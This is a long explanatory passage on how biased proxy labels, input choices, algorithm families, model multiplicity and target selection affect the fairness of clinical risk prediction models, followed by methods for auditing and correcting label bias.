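Developers often include every available input, because extra information usually helps a model fit its label. When the label is a biased proxy, fitting it more closely can make the predictions less accurate about the outcome it stands in for. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived a condition under which this must happen.

When a proxy for the true outcome serves as the label, the rule is to leave out an input if, among patients whose other inputs are the same, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round.

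In an invented example, half of a health system's patients live near its clinic and half live far away. Distant patients are slightly more likely to be ill, but doctors detect far fewer of their cases.

| | Near the clinic | Far from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 20% | 22% |
| Cases that doctors detect | 90% | 50% |
| Patients recorded as ill | 18% | 11% |
| Predicted risk with distance as an input | 18% | 11% |
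| Predicted risk without distance | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Greater distance is associated with fewer recorded cases but more actual illness. Including distance as an input therefore gives the sicker group the lower score, whereas leaving it out gives everyone the same score.

Suppose there are 1,000 nearby patients and 1,000 distant ones, and the clinic can screen 1,000 people. If the model included distance, the clinic would screen only nearby patients, 200 of whom are ill. Without distance, the clinic would have to choose at random among patients with equal scores and would screen about 210 ill people. Screening only distant patients would reach 220. Dropping distance therefore stops the model from wrongly ranking nearby patients first, but doesn't make it rank distant patients first.

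Removing distance from the model also makes predictions worse for nearby patients, whose predicted risk goes from two percentage points too low to 5.5 points too low. For distant patients, the error shrinks from 11 points to 7.5. The mean squared error across both groups falls from 62.5 to 43.3.

The general result comes from comparing two predictions, E[Y′ | X] and F = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Adding Z changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by:

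E[Var(F | X)] − 2E[Cov(F, Y | X)]

The first term measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for patients who are otherwise alike, and it is never negative. The second term depends on whether those differences match differences in the true outcome. If the predictions tend to be higher for patients whose true outcome is lower, the covariance is negative and both terms increase the error.

The simple rule about signs applies when Z shifts every prediction by a fixed amount per unit, as in a linear regression without interactions. Let c be that shift, b the corresponding difference in the true outcome, and V the variance of Z among patients with the same X. Adding Z changes the error by V(c² − 2bc). In the example, c is −7 percentage points, b is +2 and V is 0.25, so adding distance raises the error by 0.25 × (49 + 28), or about 19. Boosted trees can give distance a different effect for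 each kind of patient, so a developer would need to check the more general formula.

The formula also shows that an input can increase the error even when it shifts predictions in the right direction. Dropping the input reduces the error whenever the true difference is less than half the recorded one. An input that affects how often cases are recorded but is unrelated to the true outcome therefore makes the predictions worse.

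Such an input can even shift a prediction in the wrong direction when combined with other inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher score, because heavy policing makes another arrest more likely. Similarly, a patient who lives far from care and has two recorded illnesses probably has more unrecorded ones than a nearby patient with two.

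The researchers tested the idea on the synthetic data that Obermeyer's team released from the care management study. They trained two models to predict future spending. One had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other had only the 128 that described patients' current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected for the programme had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

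Past spending reflects past use of services, so the result fits the idea that past barriers to care can affect predictions through such inputs. But the researchers removed spending and demographics together and did not separate their effects. A model with more inputs would have selected patients less well, but the comparison does not show that anyone lost a place. The measure of need also still relied on diagnoses.

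### When dropping an input does harm

To apply the rule, a hospital needs to know how distance relates to actual illness, but it cannot tell from its diagnoses how many cases doctors miss. Even if it knows that doctors detect 90% of cases near the clinic, the 11% recorded among distant patients could result from many combinations of illness rate and detection rate.

| Cases detected among distant patients | Distant patients who are ill | Squared error with distance | Squared error without distance |
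|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 62.5 | 43.3 |
| 67% | 16.5% | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 2.7 | 17.7 |

If doctors detect 90% of cases in both groups, distant patients really are healthier, and dropping distance makes the predictions much worse. If doctors detect two-thirds of distant patients' cases, the models with and without distance do equally well. All three situations produce identical records, so a test against those records would favour the model with distance every time. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller group of patients, or checking how the choice of inputs would change under a range of plausible assumptions.

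Dropping a useful input also does harm when the label is accurate or nearly so, as leaving out race did in the colorectal cancer model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, adding an input improves predictions of the true outcome or leaves them unchanged, provided there are enough data to estimate the input's effect.

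Removing one input may also achieve little if other inputs contain the same information. A model that isn't given distance could partly infer it from a patient's postcode or usual pharmacy. The published version of the theorem therefore covers groups of inputs as well as single ones.

The rule does not justify removing every input linked to inequality. Oximeter readings are less accurate for people with darker skin, but they still fall when a patient's oxygen falls, so a model without them could miss more patients in danger. Past missed appointments predict future ones, and clinics record attendance accurately, so dropping this input would make a no-show model less accurate. The longer waits come from the decision to double-book the patients with the highest scores.

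## Does the choice of algorithm change who bears the errors?

Two models trained on the same patients, label and inputs can make different mistakes if one is a linear regression and the other uses boosted trees or a neural network. Whether the choice of algorithm matters for a particular group depends on how that group differs from other patients and whether the inputs capture that difference.

### One line for two groups

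In an invented example, 90% of a hospital's patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. The level of a blood marker, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. The risk of a complication rises with the marker in group A and falls with it in group B:

Risk in A = 0.1 + 0.4x

Risk in B = 0.5 − 0.4x

If the developers fit a linear regression with the marker as its only input, they get the average of the two lines, weighted by the size of each group:

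0.9(0.1 + 0.4x) + 0.1(0.5 − 0.4x) = 0.14 + 0.32x

| Marker | Predicted risk | True risk in A | True risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 50% | 10% |

The prediction is off by at most four percentage points for patients in A, but by up to 36 for patients in B. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it treats the higher-risk half of group A and the lower-risk half of group B. It therefore reaches two-thirds of the patients in A who will have the complication, but only a third of those in B.

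Some common checks would not reveal the problem. The average predicted risk is 30% in both groups, which is correct, and the hospital treats half of each group. The overall AUC is 0.63. Only AUCs or rates of missed cases calculated separately for each group would show the problem. The AUC is 0.66 in A and 0.34 in B, which is worse than guessing.

If the marker were still the only input, a more flexible model such as a neural network would not help. It would learn the same pooled line, which is already the best prediction for each level of the marker. Adding group membership to a plain linear regression would not help either, because that could only move group B's line up or down, and the average prediction for each group is already correct.

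Boosted trees and a linear regression with an interaction term could each learn both lines from the marker and group membership. The colorectal cancer model used such a term to let the effect of family history differ by group.

Other inputs may distinguish the groups only partly. Suppose 80% of group B and 10% of group A have a certain earlier diagnosis. For patients with a marker of 0, boosted trees that used this diagnosis instead of group membership would predict a risk of 29% with the diagnosis and 11% without it. Most of group B would get a prediction closer to their true risk of 50%, but for the fifth of the group without the diagnosis, the predicted risk would fall from 14% to 11%.

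Flexible models also need more data. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 would belong to group B, and only about ten of those would have a marker below 0.1. A risk estimate based on those ten alone would typically be wrong by about 16 percentage points.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates these problems by splitting each group's error into three parts. Developers could, in theory, train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of patients.

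- Noise is the error that would remain even if a model made the best possible use of its inputs.
- Bias, in this narrow statistical sense, is the error that arises because the average of the trained models differs from the best possible prediction.
- Variance is the error that arises because the trained models differ from one another.

For squared error, the three parts add up to the error in group g, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the gaps in each part:

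Error in g = N_g + B_g + V_g

Gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

A similar formula, with weights on some terms, applies to yes-or-no errors.

In the example, variance is close to zero with plenty of data. If the developers know which group each person belongs to but fit a plain line anyway, noise is 0.197 in both groups, while bias is 0.0005 in A and 0.043 in B. The gap in error between the groups comes entirely from bias, and a more flexible model would close it. If the inputs contain nothing that distinguishes the groups, the line is the best possible prediction, and the same gap counts as noise.

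The remedy for a gap in bias is a model that can fit both groups, and the remedy for a gap in variance is data from more patients. A gap in noise can be reduced by adding inputs that explain more of what happens to the worse-predicted group. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can have equal errors only by adding bias or variance. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap in error equals the gap in noise. Changing the algorithm can then equalise the errors only by making some predictions worse than the best possible, for example those for the group with less noise.

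Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data. Bias and noise are hard to measure when there are many inputs. But noise depends on the inputs and not on the algorithm, so it cancels out when developers compare two models that use the same inputs. They can also plot each group's error as the number of training patients, n, increases. The error often follows a curve of this form:

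Error in g = α_g × n^(−β_g) + δ_g

The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If δ_g differs between groups, collecting more of the same data will not close the gap.

Chen and colleagues applied these ideas to clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at one hospital. A logistic regression predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.81, but its errors differed across five ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Some of the gaps shrank as the researchers added training data. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests looking for better inputs for these patients.

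Another experiment used a census dataset to predict which people had high incomes. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men and women in how often high earners were missed by 40%. Changing the algorithm mattered less, since random forests (which average many decision trees), single decision trees and logistic regression gave similar results. In preliminary tests, fitting a separate model to each group increased errors in both groups because each model had fewer people to learn from.

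This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. In the hypothetical care programme that used spending to measure illness, a model that predicted spending perfectly would have no bias, variance or noise in either group, but the programme would still pass over sicker people in group B.

### Linear models and boosted trees

Gorham, Hardy and colleagues (2025) compared two model families on the same inputs in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*. They wanted to predict which children would enter foster care or another placement outside the home within a year, so that health staff could offer their families support beforehand. The data covered 31,518 children in two mainly rural Ohio counties, all with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

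The two families were LASSO, a regression with a penalty that removes weak inputs, and boosted trees. The researchers measured performance with a partial AUC, which covers only thresholds that flag at most 10% of the children who are not placed. As with an ordinary AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Black children | White children | P value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, without race | 0.536 | 0.567 | 0.02 |
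| LASSO, with race | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.11 |
| Boosted trees, without race | 0.575 | 0.574 | 0.95 |
| Boosted trees, with race | 0.580 | 0.583 | 0.81 |

When race was left out of the inputs, switching from LASSO to boosted trees raised the partial AUC by 0.039 for Black children and by 0.007 for White children. One would expect this difference if the inputs contained patterns for Black children that LASSO could not represent, making its statistical bias larger for them than for White children.

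The evidence is weak, though. Only 43 Black children in the data had a placement. The researchers reported no test of whether the racial gap differed between LASSO and boosted trees, and a significant gap in one but not the other does not show that the gaps differ. The advantage of boosted trees also disappeared at thresholds that flagged more than about 15% of the children who were not placed. Over the full range of thresholds, all four models predicted placements better for White children.

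Gorham and colleagues suggest that the models lacked information about parents, families and the child welfare system that mattered more for Black children. If so, the gap in errors would come from noise, and no algorithm could close it with the same inputs. The label is also questionable, because it records what the authorities decided and not whether a child was in danger. In 2022, Black children were 14% of American children but 21% of those entering foster care. A model that predicts placements more accurately for Black children might just be reproducing the authorities' decisions more closely.

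*A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* reports larger differences among seven model families that predict heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes. The table shows AUCs by race for two of the families.

| Outcome and model | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, random forest | 0.770 | 0.704 |
| Heart attack, penalised regression | 0.681 | 0.706 |
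| Stroke, random forest | 0.741 | 0.696 |
| Stroke, penalised regression | 0.685 | 0.698 |

The two models ranked White patients almost equally well, but the regression ranked Black patients much less accurately than the random forest did. A hospital with mostly White patients could compare overall AUCs and conclude that the choice of model hardly mattered. These figures have no confidence intervals, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

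Other comparisons found gaps between patient groups with every algorithm family tested. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study in which Lucas and colleagues used logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network to predict 30-day readmission in 112,077 patients after colorectal cancer surgery. AUCs and error rates differed significantly between racial groups in all four models, though the neural network did best on the study's fairness test, which compared how often each group received a favourable prediction. In *Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths*, all five algorithm families performed unequally across groups of cancer patients, and most did worse for the largest groups.

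The model that looks fairer can also be less accurate. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* compared two models on simulated hospital readmissions. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.801 and flagged 39% of women and 22% of men. A random forest had a lower AUC, 0.737, but a smaller gap, flagging 42% of women and 35% of men. The researchers generated the readmissions from a linear formula, which gave the regression an advantage it might not have with real patients.

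### X-ray models

Modern imaging models often start with an encoder, a large neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Developers then train a smaller model on those numbers to recognise a disease. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether the choice of encoder affects racial gaps. They combined nine public encoders with 13 chest X-ray findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, to make 117 models. They evaluated each model at two American hospitals that had recorded patients' race.

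None of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital. But when the researchers used a single threshold for everyone, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and six at the second.

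The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed cases. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically raised false alarms on 28% of White patients' X-rays without the finding and 13% of Hispanic patients'. When X-rays did show the finding, the models typically missed it in 30% of White patients' X-rays and 50% of Hispanic patients'. This pattern arises when a model ranks patients about equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall.

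The researchers then made 299 more models from other encoders, including 22 that they had trained further on chest X-rays. They tried three training methods, balanced the training images by race, and removed mentions of race, sex and age from the written reports that accompanied some images. None of this removed the gaps in false alarms. The typical gap was 0.096 with race-balanced training and 0.093 with a randomly weighted encoder.

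The AUCs may still have differed between racial groups. At the first hospital, the typical test could detect only a racial gap in AUC of about 0.08 or more, and the typical observed gap was 0.06. Every model used logistic regression as its final step, so the study does not cover neural networks trained end to end. The result also does not extend to age, since 64 of the 117 models had significant gaps in AUC between age groups.

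The study also shows that a fairness test can mislead if it treats images from the same patient as independent. The researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so any remaining gap was due to chance. Tests that treated each image as a separate patient still found a significant gap in false alarms 52% of the time, while tests that kept each patient's images together found one 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The Ohio placement data contained about 26 monthly records per child, so if the tests on those data treated months as independent, their P values are too small.

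A more complex final step does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups either. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adapting the same fixed encoder. The most complex, with about 38 million adjustable parameters, was the most accurate for all eight labels tested. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the simplest. But it narrowed the gaps between groups for some labels and widened them for others.

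Gupta and colleagues also measured how easily software could recover a patient's race from each model's internal data. Race was hardest to recover from the versions that used only the encoder's early layers, yet these versions had some of the largest gaps in performance. A model that contains more information about race therefore does not necessarily treat racial groups more unequally.

### Simpler models and private training

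Developers often use regularisation, a penalty on complexity that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. It reduces variance but adds bias, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to preserve fairness.

The invented example with the blood marker shows why a small group can lose more. Suppose the developers know each patient's group and fit two lines, but penalise any difference, d, between the slopes. The true difference is −0.8. If group B's share of the patients is p, the model minimises:

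p(1 − p)/12 × (d + 0.8)² + λd²

The first term is the extra prediction error from getting d wrong, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When B makes up 10% of patients, p(1 − p)/12 is 0.0075, and setting λ to the same value halves the difference to −0.4. For a patient with a marker of 0, the predicted risk then falls from the correct 50% to 32% in B, but rises only from 10% to 12% in A.

If the groups were equal in size, the same penalty would reduce the difference by only about a quarter, and the patient in B would get a prediction of 45%. The penalty has more effect when one group is small because fitting a small group well adds less to the model's overall accuracy.

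Differential privacy also limits what a model can learn from a few patients. This training method caps how much each record can change the model and adds random noise, which makes it hard to find out whether any particular person's record was in the data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which the method widened accuracy gaps for under-represented groups. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that only a handful of medical studies had examined the question, and that the results depended heavily on context.

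*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger tests, with 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The researchers trained the same neural network from five starting points, with and without privacy protection, and compared AUCs across three age groups and between the sexes. The table shows averages over the five datasets at the strictest privacy setting.

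| Starting point | Age gap without privacy | Age gap with privacy | AUC of worst-served group with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.782 |
| Chest X-rays, with private training | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.697 |
| Everyday pictures without labels | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.663 |
| Everyday pictures with labels | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.613 |
| Random weights | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.498 |

Training with privacy protections widened the age gap for three sets of starting weights and narrowed it for two. The model that started from random weights had the narrowest gap, but it did no better than guessing for any group, so a developer who compared only gaps would have picked the worst model in the table. The study did not examine race.

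### Equally accurate models, different patients

Even within one model family, developers can get different results by changing the random numbers that start training or the patients in the training set. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the term multiplicity to mean that several equally accurate models exist that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. For example, two credit models can make identical decisions even though one relies on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

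More accurate models can have more multiplicity. A winding boundary between high-risk and low-risk patients that fits the data better than a straight line can also shift in more places, and each shift changes the decisions for patients close to that part of the boundary.

In medicine, the decision often depends on a limited number of places. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, studied programmes that admit the patients with the highest scores until they are full. Let h₀ be the best model, L(h) the error of a model h, and ε the extra error that the developers are willing to accept. The set of near-optimal models is:

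R = {h : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}

A patient is stable if every model in the set makes the same decision about them, and flippable if at least one makes a different decision from h₀. The researchers measured multiplicity as the share of patients admitted by h₀ whom at least one other near-optimal model would reject.

Checking every possible model would be impossible, but linear regression offers a shortcut. After a suitable rescaling of the inputs, the near-optimal models are those whose weights, w, lie close to the best model's weights, w₀:

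‖w − w₀‖² ≤ ε

The difference between the scores of patients i and j can therefore change by at most √ε × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, so the gap between patients with similar inputs cannot change much. If a programme has 100 places and at least 100 people are ahead of a patient by more than this limit, no near-optimal model can admit that patient. For patients this rule doesn't settle, the researchers used optimisation software to find the highest and lowest rank each could get.

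### Combining several targets

Hospitals do not have to choose a single target. They can predict several outcomes, put the predictions on a common scale and combine them in a weighted average:

Score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + α_Kŷ_K

Each ŷ is the prediction for one target, and the weights α add up to 1. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing services, adds up the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits.

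In an invented example, three patients compete for one place. Patient P has standardised predictions of 2.0 for cost and 0 for illness, patient Q has 0 for cost and 2.0 for illness, and patient R has 1.2 for both.

| Weight on illness | P's score | Q's score | R's score | Who gets the place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 | P |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | R |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Q |

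R would not get the place if the hospital used only one target, but would rank first if it combined the two with any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Combining targets can therefore help people whom every single-target model ranks too low to admit.

A hospital could instead combine the outcomes first and train one model to predict the result. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same scores with ordinary linear regression. The scores may differ with boosted trees or neural networks, so developers who use them also have to choose whether to combine the outcomes before or after prediction.

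### Does the target matter more than the model?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared the two sources of multiplicity on the synthetic data from the care management study, with total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as targets. When they kept one target and varied the model, slightly more than 2% of places could go to different patients with total cost as the target, and just over 1% with chronic conditions. These shares rose quickly at first as they accepted less accurate models, but soon levelled off. When they instead varied the weights on the three targets, the decision could change for nearly 5% of patients.

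These percentages may not be directly comparable. According to the paper's formulas, the figures for a single target are shares of the patients admitted, while the figure for several targets is a share of everyone in the sample. If the percentages were calculated that way, putting them on the same basis would probably make the difference larger, because only a small fraction of patients are admitted.

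The choice of target also affected the racial make-up of the programme. Across the single-target models, the Black share of the top-scoring 3% of patients varied by more than ten percentage points, while the share of costs or illness these patients accounted for varied by less than five. The combination of targets that would admit the most Black patients gave 95% of the weight to chronic conditions, 5% to total cost and none to avoidable cost. The resulting model still captured a reasonable share of each outcome.

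Many patients would get the same decision however the three targets were weighted. If the programme admitted the top 10%, more than half of those selected would have a place under every weighting. With fewer places, that share would be smaller.

The study used artificial data and linear regression, and a more flexible family of models might produce more variation within a single target. It also didn't follow patients to see who would benefit from a place in the program. But its result agrees with the original care management study, where changing only the label also changed who was selected.

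### An opportunity or a sign of arbitrariness?

Black and colleagues see multiplicity partly as an opportunity, because when several models are equally accurate, a hospital can choose the one that treats groups most equally without giving up any accuracy. A hospital that chooses on accuracy alone is unlikely to end up with that model. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that people who lose out when a hospital chooses the more equal model have no special grounds for complaint, because no model is the single correct one and so nobody is entitled to the decision a particular model would have made.

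The same argument makes it harder to justify refusing a patient. Someone denied a nurse's visits can ask why the hospital used this model when an equally accurate one would have admitted them. Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary decisions, which nobody thought about, from random ones, which someone deliberately left to chance. A lottery among equally needy patients is random, and a hospital can defend it, but a place that depends on the numbers a developer happened to use to start the training is arbitrary.

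Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think arbitrariness is a serious problem only when many institutions use the same algorithm, so that one bad score shuts a person out everywhere. A job applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply to another employer. But patients often cannot easily change insurer or hospital, and a few vendors' products may score patients at many health systems. Other legal scholars want protection from arbitrary decisions even where institutions use different algorithms.

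Decisions about stable patients are easier to justify, because the hospital can tell them that every acceptable model gave the same result. But that justification is only as good as the set of acceptable models. If every model in the set predicts a target that depends on access to care, a patient who rarely sees a doctor could be excluded by all of them and still be very ill.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues include the choice of target in their definition of multiplicity, while Black and colleagues leave it out. The difference matters for fairness because two near-optimal models of the same target serve the same aim, so a hospital gives up little by choosing the fairer one. Moving weight in the target from cost to illness changes the aim, and a manager who cares about the budget could reasonably object. But the hospital can explain the change of target to a patient who loses a place because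 of it, and the patient can dispute the reason.

Picking the fairest of many models also has a practical limit, because gaps between groups vary by chance, especially when a group is small. In the X-ray study, the typical racial gap in AUC at the first hospital was 0.060, but sampling alone would have produced a gap of about 0.046 even if the models had worked equally well for every group. A developer who trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap may just have been lucky, and would need to test that model on new patients to find out.

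## How can these biases be found and corrected?

An ordinary test compares a model's predictions with its label, so it cannot show that the label is a poor measure. To check this, a team has to decide what the model should predict and then look for evidence of it other than the label.

### Stating what the model should predict

The Algorithmic Bias Playbook (Obermeyer and others, 2021) has four steps, in which an organisation lists the algorithms it uses, screens each one for bias, retrains or drops the biased ones, and sets up procedures to prevent new problems.

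The Playbook calls the construct an algorithm should predict its ideal target, and calls its label the actual target. In *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an essay for the American think tank Brookings, Obermeyer and his co-authors say the list should include both targets for every algorithm, along with its owner, its source and the patients it serves. They want one senior person, the steward, to be responsible for the whole list.

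An ideal target has to be specific enough to check. For a care programme, "health need" is too vague. A better target is "the number of serious flare-ups this patient would have next year without the programme". It includes "without the programme" because, as Tal (2023) argues, decision-makers often want to know what would happen under different care, while labels record what did happen.

Hospital staff can screen an algorithm for bias with two graphs. The first plots the average of the actual target, which is what the algorithm was trained to predict, against the algorithm's score, with a separate line for each group. Gaps between the lines can be a sign of problems such as unrepresentative training data. The second graph replaces the actual target with the ideal target, which is what the algorithm should predict. The care management algorithm would have passed the first test, because costs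 were similar across groups at each score, but failed the second. Both graphs require only scores, groups and outcomes, so a hospital can screen a product without seeing the vendor's code.

The repair is difficult when nobody records the ideal target, so the essay is too optimistic in calling it "simply a matter of matching" the actual target more closely to the ideal one. The second graph requires data on the ideal target, and if the hospital had good data on it for every patient, its developers could have used them as the label. In practice, the team needs a measure that is good enough for an audit, even if it is available for too few patients or is too expensive to use for training.

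*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* concludes that fairness metrics are useful for detecting gaps between groups but cannot explain the cause or guide a remedy. To look for causes, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has users define what a model predicts and how staff should use it before they look at its performance or answer 11 questions about possible sources of bias.

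### Testing the label before training

Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and have developed ways to check their measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts these checks to algorithms. The checks cover reliability (whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed) and seven aspects of validity (whether it measures the right thing).

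The table applies their questions to a recorded diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, the label that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried to correct with British data.

| Question | Answer for recorded kidney disease |
|---|---|
| Reliability: would an unchanged patient get the same label again? | Often not in early disease, because the label depends on whether a doctor orders a test |
| Face validity: do the labels look plausible? | Yes, people with diabetes or high blood pressure have more diagnoses |
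| Content validity: does the label cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it leaves out undiagnosed disease and partly measures testing |
| Convergent validity: does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Only partly, since doctors had diagnosed an estimated 58% of cases after five years |
| Discriminant validity: does it avoid measuring something else? | No, it partly reflects how closely doctors monitor people with diabetes |
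| Predictive validity: is it related to relevant outcomes outside the label? | Developers could check who later needs dialysis |
| Hypothesis validity: does it support what researchers already believe about the disease? | Developers could check whether kidney disease becomes more common with age |
| Consequential validity: what happens if people use it? | People whom doctors rarely test get low scores, which could lead to even fewer tests |

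In the British data, about 2.5% of people with early kidney disease or none had the urine test in any six-month period. At that rate, someone whose disease stayed at an early stage for five years would have only a 22% chance of being tested in that time (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

Diabetes nearly doubled a person's predicted odds of kidney disease with the ordinary label, but raised them by 48% with the corrected one. If the correction is right, about half of the extra odds came from closer monitoring rather than disease. Diabetes affected testing far more than sex, ethnicity or deprivation did, so a team that audited the label only by race and sex would have missed the largest distortion.

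Jacobs and Wallach apply several of the questions to the care management algorithm. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, which they treat as a sign of poor discriminant validity because Black Americans have worse health on average. This is weak evidence, since Black patients made up only 12% of the sample. The comparison of illness at equal scores is much stronger evidence.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn against testing a label only against measures with the same flaw. Two models that both use arrests to measure crime will tend to agree, as will two hospital models that both use diagnoses. They regard validity as a matter of degree, so no fixed threshold separates valid labels from invalid ones. The questions help a team decide which groups to compare and which other measures to look for.

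### Auditing against a second outcome

Once a model exists, the team can audit it by comparing its scores with an outcome that depends less on access to care, such as a laboratory value. As in the care management study, the team checks whether patients with the same score have the same average value of this outcome across groups.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows what such a check can prove. Suppose illness affects a variable Z, and equally ill people have the same distribution of Z regardless of group. If patients with the same score are equally ill in both groups, they will also have the same average Z. So if average Z differs between the groups at the same score, the groups also differ in illness at that score.

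Finding no gap in Z is less informative, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference. In an invented example, 20% of patients in A and 30% in B are ill at the same score, and a blood test is positive in 60% of ill people and 40% of healthy people. The test will be positive in 44% of patients in A and 46% in B, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two. The auditors would need more than 30 times as many patients to detect the smaller gap.

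Some common laboratory values, including HbA1c and creatinine, differ between groups even among equally ill people. An audit that relied on either value could find a gap where none exists or miss a real one. An audit of routine results also leaves out people who never see a doctor, because they have no blood tests.

The reasoning changes if the second outcome is a cause of what the team cares about instead of a result of it. High blood pressure, for instance, causes strokes. If people with the same blood pressure have the same stroke risk in both groups, a score that passes the audit for blood pressure will also treat the groups alike for strokes, but a score that fails the audit may still treat them alike for strokes.

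### Comparing labels with AEquity

AEquity is a method for comparing possible labels using a small part of the data, before anyone trains the final model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, calculate it as follows:

1. They take a sample with equal numbers of Black and White patients and pick out those with a particular label, such as high cost.
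2. For each racial group, they train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct the original.
3. They repeat the training with different numbers of patients and plot the reconstruction error against the sample size.
4. They fit a curve to the plot and use its second derivative, which describes how the rate of improvement changes, to estimate how many patients the network needs.

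The result is on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so an increase of 1 means the network needs twice as many patients. A higher value suggests that the group is more varied or harder to learn about. If the values for Black and White patients with the same label differ, the label may select different kinds of people from each group.

Gulamali and colleagues tested the method on 1,024 patients, using the three labels from the care management study. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52) when total cost was the label, which means one group needed about 39% more patients than the other (2^0.47 = 1.39). When active chronic conditions were the label, the gap did not differ significantly from zero (−0.04 to 0.16).

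With only about 3% of the data, AEquity therefore identified the same label that the original researchers had preferred. Among low-risk patients, however, the gaps were significant for all three labels, though smallest for chronic conditions.

AEquity does not measure whether patients are equally ill. Data from two groups could be equally easy to reconstruct even if one group is much sicker, and the difficulty could differ between equally sick groups that have different diseases. Gulamali and colleagues also used AEquity to choose between labels for death in a national health survey. It gave a racial gap of 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so they chose five years. But deaths are usually well recorded, and a gap may only mean that Black and White people die of different causes. A hospital that needs to predict who will die within a year also cannot switch to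 the five-year label just because its gap is smaller.

AEquity can also help a team decide whether to collect data equally from all groups or mainly from one. With one neural network for chest X-rays, using AEquity to guide data collection cut the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding. The benefit was less consistent with a larger network. For a collapsed lung, for example, the gap fell only from 0.074 to 0.070.

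### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a new label | It is closer to the construct in every group | The model may predict the old label less well |
| Combine several labels | The errors in the parts are small or cancel out | Someone has to choose and defend the weights |
| Collect better outcomes for a sample | The people in the sample resemble the rest | Tests, staff time and patients' time |
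| Model the errors in the label | The team knows how the errors arise | Specialist work, and a wrong correction if the assumptions fail |
| Change the inputs | The team knows how each input relates to the true outcome | Dropping a useful input makes predictions worse |
| Change the type of model | The label is right and the model fits one group badly | More data, and sometimes a model that is harder to explain |

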